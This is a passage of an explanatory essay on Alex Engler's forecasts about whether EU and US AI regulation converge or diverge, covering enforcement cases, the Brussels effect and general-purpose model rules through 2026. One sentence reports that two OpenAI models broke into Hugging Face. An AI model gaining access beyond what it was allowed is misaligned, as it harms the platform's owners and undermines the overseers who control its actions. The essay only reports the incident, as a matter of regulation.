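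- In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It said that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.
- In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate false product reviews.

These cases support Engler's forecast, at least for 2022 to 2024. Two concerned hiring and facial recognition, which the draft AI Act also treated as high-risk, and in both the US agencies acted before any European company was subject to the high-risk rules. None of the cases depended on a new rule from Engler's list. The main advantage of the sectoral system was that agencies could use decades-old laws without waiting for Congress. The iTutorGroup case didn't require a theory of algorithmic bias, because the software rejected applicants using an explicit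 age limit.

But the forecast compares American agencies only with the AI Act, and Europeans already had some enforceable rights against automated decisions. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. In 2021, a year before the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, Uber had to reinstate six drivers whom its algorithm alone had fired, as Engler noted in his 2023 paper. It is therefore hard to say that the US was ahead, at least in regulating how companies manage workers.

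The American lead was also easy to undo, because the agencies didn't need a new law to reverse course. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, and by then the EEOC had closed its pending charges based only on disparate impact. The EU has also postponed its high-risk duties, but it had to amend the AI Act to do so, and the duties still have a start date. For a company selling a résumé screener in late 2026, private lawsuits and state laws in the US, and the GDPR and equality law in Europe, are likely to be more pressing concerns than the EEOC or the AI Act's high-risk duties.

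### Appointments, orders and a Senate bill

The appointments that Engler took as a sign of new priorities were short-lived. Meredith Whittaker left the FTC in 2022 to run Signal, the messaging service. Suresh Venkatasubramanian returned to Brown University the same year, after helping to write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Rashida Richardson also left the White House science office. Hiring critics of AI was some evidence of what the administration wanted, but advisers could not give an agency new powers.

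When Engler wrote, the science office had only called for the *Blueprint*, which came out in October 2022. It set out five principles for protecting people from harmful AI, but it was not binding, and Engler later described agencies' responses as a "patchwork". Earlier, in late 2020, the first Trump administration's budget office had told agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. According to a Stanford report that Engler cited, only five of 41 major agencies had produced a plan by December 2022, and only the health department's was thorough.

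In August 2025, President Trump revoked the July 2021 competition order, which had helped persuade Margrethe Vestager that there was a "lot of alignment". By then, Khan had left the FTC and Vestager had left the Commission.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have created an FTC office to enforce researchers' access to platform data, did not become law under Biden. Senators reintroduced it in 2023, but it expired again when that Congress ended. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, includes a similar right of access. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted its public data.

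## Why did Engler write in 2023 that the two sides diverge?

Engler reached a different conclusion in 2023 mainly because he was comparing binding rules, which the EU was adding much faster than the United States. In February 2022, he had mostly looked at which way the United States was moving. In between, he studied whether the EU could spread its AI rules abroad without any agreement.

### Would the market spread the EU's rules?

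In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, June 2022), Engler examined the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries because of the EU's market of 450 million consumers. Companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe may follow it everywhere, because one process is cheaper than two. They then oppose conflicting laws elsewhere, which makes other governments more likely to pass laws like the EU's. The Brussels effect is why many websites around the world ask visitors to accept cookies.

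Some EU politicians hoped the AI Act would have the same effect and gave this as a reason to pass it quickly. Engler thought they would be mostly disappointed. He expected the outcome to depend on how much it costs a company to keep separate versions of an AI system.

Engler expected EU rules to have a strong effect on AI in physical products. A factory that makes medical devices saves money by running one production line and one set of safety tests, so it will tend to build everything to the EU's standard. Exporters, foreign governments and international standards bodies would all try to influence that standard, so the EU wouldn't write it alone. He also expected a strong effect on international platforms. LinkedIn's algorithms for finding job candidates use data from its whole network, so the company would find it hard to change them only for Europe.

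Developers of localised software, such as résumé screeners, already build separate models for different jobs and languages, so they can apply the EU's requirements only to their European models. They might keep performance logs everywhere, since that costs little once the logging works. But human oversight and quality management are expensive, and Engler thought many companies would skip them outside the EU.

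Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written a report predicting a Brussels effect, debated this with Engler in November. In the transcript, interface's *Policy Debate* (2022), they largely agree about how the effect works. Anderljung was more confident that it would occur, possibly even for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build systems on. He pointed out that separate versions become much more expensive if a rule forces a company to retrain a model from scratch.

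If Engler was right about localised software, companies would not close the gap between the EU and the US on hiring or credit, so Americans' protection would depend on American law. In the June paper he urged the Biden administration not to wait for the EU, and complained that only the health department had given a thorough account of its powers over AI.

### Eight kinds of AI

In his April 2023 Brookings paper, Engler divided AI into eight types of application and listed what the EU and the US had done or were planning for each.

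| Type of AI | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on hiring, education and finance | GDPR; high-risk duties in the draft AI Act | Patchwork of agency oversight |
| Consumer products | AI requirements in existing product checks, under the draft Act | Changes by individual agencies |
| Chatbots | Disclosure, under the draft Act | No policy entered |
| Social media feeds and moderation | Digital Services Act | No policy entered |
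| Algorithms on shopping sites | Digital Markets Act; competition cases | No policy entered |
| Foundation models | Proposals for the draft Act | No policy entered |
| Facial recognition | Limits in the draft Act; GDPR fines | NIST's accuracy tests |
| Targeted advertising | GDPR fines; Digital Services Act | Individual lawsuits |

Engler found "near perfect overlap" in the two sides' stated principles. The AI Act, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's framework all include accuracy, safety, security, non-discrimination, transparency, explainability and privacy, with minor variations. But he saw "far more areas of divergence than convergence" in the rules themselves, because the EU covered more applications and had more binding rules for each. Only five of 41 major US agencies had produced their required AI plans.

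The count of four blanks is approximate. Social media and shopping sites have separate rows, which match two separate EU laws, and merging the rows would leave three blanks out of seven. On the EU side, the entries for consumer products, chatbots and foundation models came entirely from a law still under negotiation. Engler also left out American state laws and governments' own use of AI, on which the US had issued policies. But his verdict doesn't depend on the count, because even where both columns have an entry, the EU usually had, or was planning, general duties for companies, while the US had tests, lawsuits or scattered agency action.

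### Old laws and new powers

Engler argued that the two sides diverged because American agencies could only adapt existing laws, while the EU was writing new ones. No agency in any sector, Engler wrote, had the authority to enforce all of the *Blueprint*'s principles. To go further, agencies would have to bring novel lawsuits, often without any explicit power to regulate algorithms. European regulators would have clear powers to investigate and could impose large fines.

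Old laws also produce different kinds of rules from the AI Act's. Engler suggested that the US Securities and Exchange Commission might require algorithms that recommend investments to serve the investor's best interest. That could be a valuable protection, but it would not match the AI Act's requirements for documentation, data quality and risk management.

Engler wanted changes on both sides. He thought American agencies might need more staff, the power to demand documents and clearer authority to make rules. He also thought the EU should let regulators adapt the requirements for high-risk AI to each sector, because one inflexible set of rules would be harder to reconcile with the American system.

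Engler still credited the Trade and Technology Council with "early success" on AI and counted its three AI projects among its most concrete results. He called the roadmap on measurement a set of sensible first steps that committed the governments to little more. He also worried that the EU would need so many technical standards so quickly that it might settle them before American regulators had properly engaged. He could praise the council and still conclude that the two sides were diverging, because the council's work was separate from lawmaking.

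### Had Engler changed his mind?

Engler did not explain how the 2023 paper related to his 2022 article, so this explanation is inferred from the two texts. The difference seems to come more from a change in the question he asked than from a change in his views. In the February 2022 Brookings commentary, he compared the Biden administration with its predecessor and found Biden's closer to the EU. In 2023 he compared American rules with European ones. A government can do much more than it used to and still fall further behind one that is moving faster. The 2022 article was also mainly about shared aims and which uses of AI were covered, and Engler had not predicted consistent rules.

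Events explain part of the difference. By April 2023 the EU had enacted the Digital Services Act, while the US had published the *Blueprint* only as non-binding guidance. The Council of the EU had also proposed rules for general-purpose models, which were missing from both the Commission's original draft and Engler's 2022 article.

Engler did reverse his judgment on online platforms, though. In 2022 he saw a new Senate bill on researchers' access to platform data as a sign of possible consensus, but in 2023 he wrote that the US had nothing comparable to the EU's platform laws and that its debate was not moving toward a clear consensus. He also wrote that the emerging rules for hiring and finance, two of the areas where he had earlier seen a resemblance, were "already leading towards significant misalignment".

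Engler still thought that some American agencies were ahead of many European ones, which he called counterintuitive. Few people expected Congress to pass a general AI law, so those agencies had started work under their existing powers. But he now expected European regulators to catch up once the AI Act gave them new authority and money. He also repeated a point from his Brussels effect paper, that conflicting rules would do less immediate harm in hiring and credit, where companies already tailor many models to particular places.

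### Later comparisons

Most later comparisons support Engler's 2023 conclusion, and under President Trump the two governments' aims have diverged too. In *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the *Blueprint* at the White House, cites a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025 in which Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The near-identical principles that Engler found in 2023 were partly those of the Biden administration, which has since left office.

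Nelson still saw some alignment. The Trump administration's budget office had labelled certain federal uses of AI "high-impact", including some biometric identification in public places, and required agencies to manage the risks. Nelson thought this followed the spirit of the AI Act's bans. The comparison is generous, because the American guidance allows these uses under conditions and applies only to the government's own AI, so it creates no new duties for companies selling AI to private customers.

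Engler compared the EU with the US federal government, so he missed some of the American rules most like the EU's, which come from states and cities. Federal agencies have used general consumer and civil rights law against AI, so Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) go too far when they write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that no federal law or regulation applies to AI systems such as large language models. But they also describe a New York City law that forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. This law applies before a tool has harmed anyone, so it is closer to the AI Act than the federal hiring guidance was. Colorado had also adopted a law requiring "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination by AI, although a task force was still working on changes to it.

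Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, compared the EU and US systems in privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. They conclude that the EU uses the language of rights mainly to manage risk and keep its institutions stable, while the US prefers to let markets adapt. They accept that the two systems differ but dispute the usual explanation, that Europe protects rights while America leaves companies alone. If they are right, the overlap in principles that Engler found is weak evidence that the rules are converging, just as the shared phrase "risk-based" is.

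Crum (2025) is more hopeful in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*. Crum expects governments to try different rules for AI, watch each other's results and copy what works, since all of them have to balance innovation against safety. On this view, divergence can be a stage in learning. But governments have to want to learn from each other, and Crum reports that the United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, one of Crum's main examples of a broad consensus.

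Like Engler, Crum doubts the AI Act will become a world standard, but they disagree about physical products. Engler expected the Act to have its strongest effect there, because factories are expensive to duplicate. Crum thinks companies can easily vary the AI inside a car or a medical device between markets. Both could be partly right, since a maker can load different software into identical hardware. The Act's duties for such products don't start until August 2028, so there is no evidence yet to settle the disagreement.

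### General-purpose models

In his 2022 article Engler proposed nothing on general-purpose models, and at the November debate he called the Council's plan to regulate them "deeply confused". He argued that the risk depended on how someone used a model, and that a general standard for the model would not make every use safe. He wanted developers to give the companies that build on their models the information they need. The final AI Act requires this, and it also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks.

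In April 2023 Engler saw "no strong evidence" that the US planned anything similar. Six months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and safety tests. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, a 2024 comparison co-written by a policy officer at the EU's AI Office, found that the two sides agreed on the need for documentation, evaluation and cybersecurity. Both also set thresholds based on the computation used in training. The EU presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the US set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The main weakness of Biden's order was that a later president could revoke it, as Trump did on 20 January 2025.

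On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order to the Biden requirement. It also notes that, a day earlier, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement to access Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. The Commission gained formal powers over developers on 2 August.

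| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act | An executive order; export-control law in Anthropic's case |
| Models covered | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks | Models that the National Security Agency's director designates |
| Main concerns | Cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of human control, fundamental rights | Cybersecurity |
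| Government access | The Commission can require it | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Penalties | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in the order |

The EU can also demand documents and order a company to reduce a model's risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

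But the Office may struggle to use all this authority. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

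The American order looks much weaker on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organizations that the government had vetted.

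The Anthropic case fits Engler's account of agencies stretching old law. The department apparently acted after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized it for doing so without formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export-control law a "strained fit". The department apparently reasoned that giving a foreigner access amounts to an export, but its own export bureau had said that potential access alone does not count. In May 2025 the bureau had also rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its control list.

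Engler expected reliance on old law to leave American agencies weak, and in regulating hiring it largely did. In national security, however, it made the government quick to act and hard to predict. The Commerce Department forced a model off the market seven weeks before the European Commission had any enforcement powers over such models. Developers could read most of their European duties in advance, while the Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

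The administration could not easily turn this practice into a formal licensing system. According to a Just Security analysis of the June order, mandatory licensing would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly block it without either.
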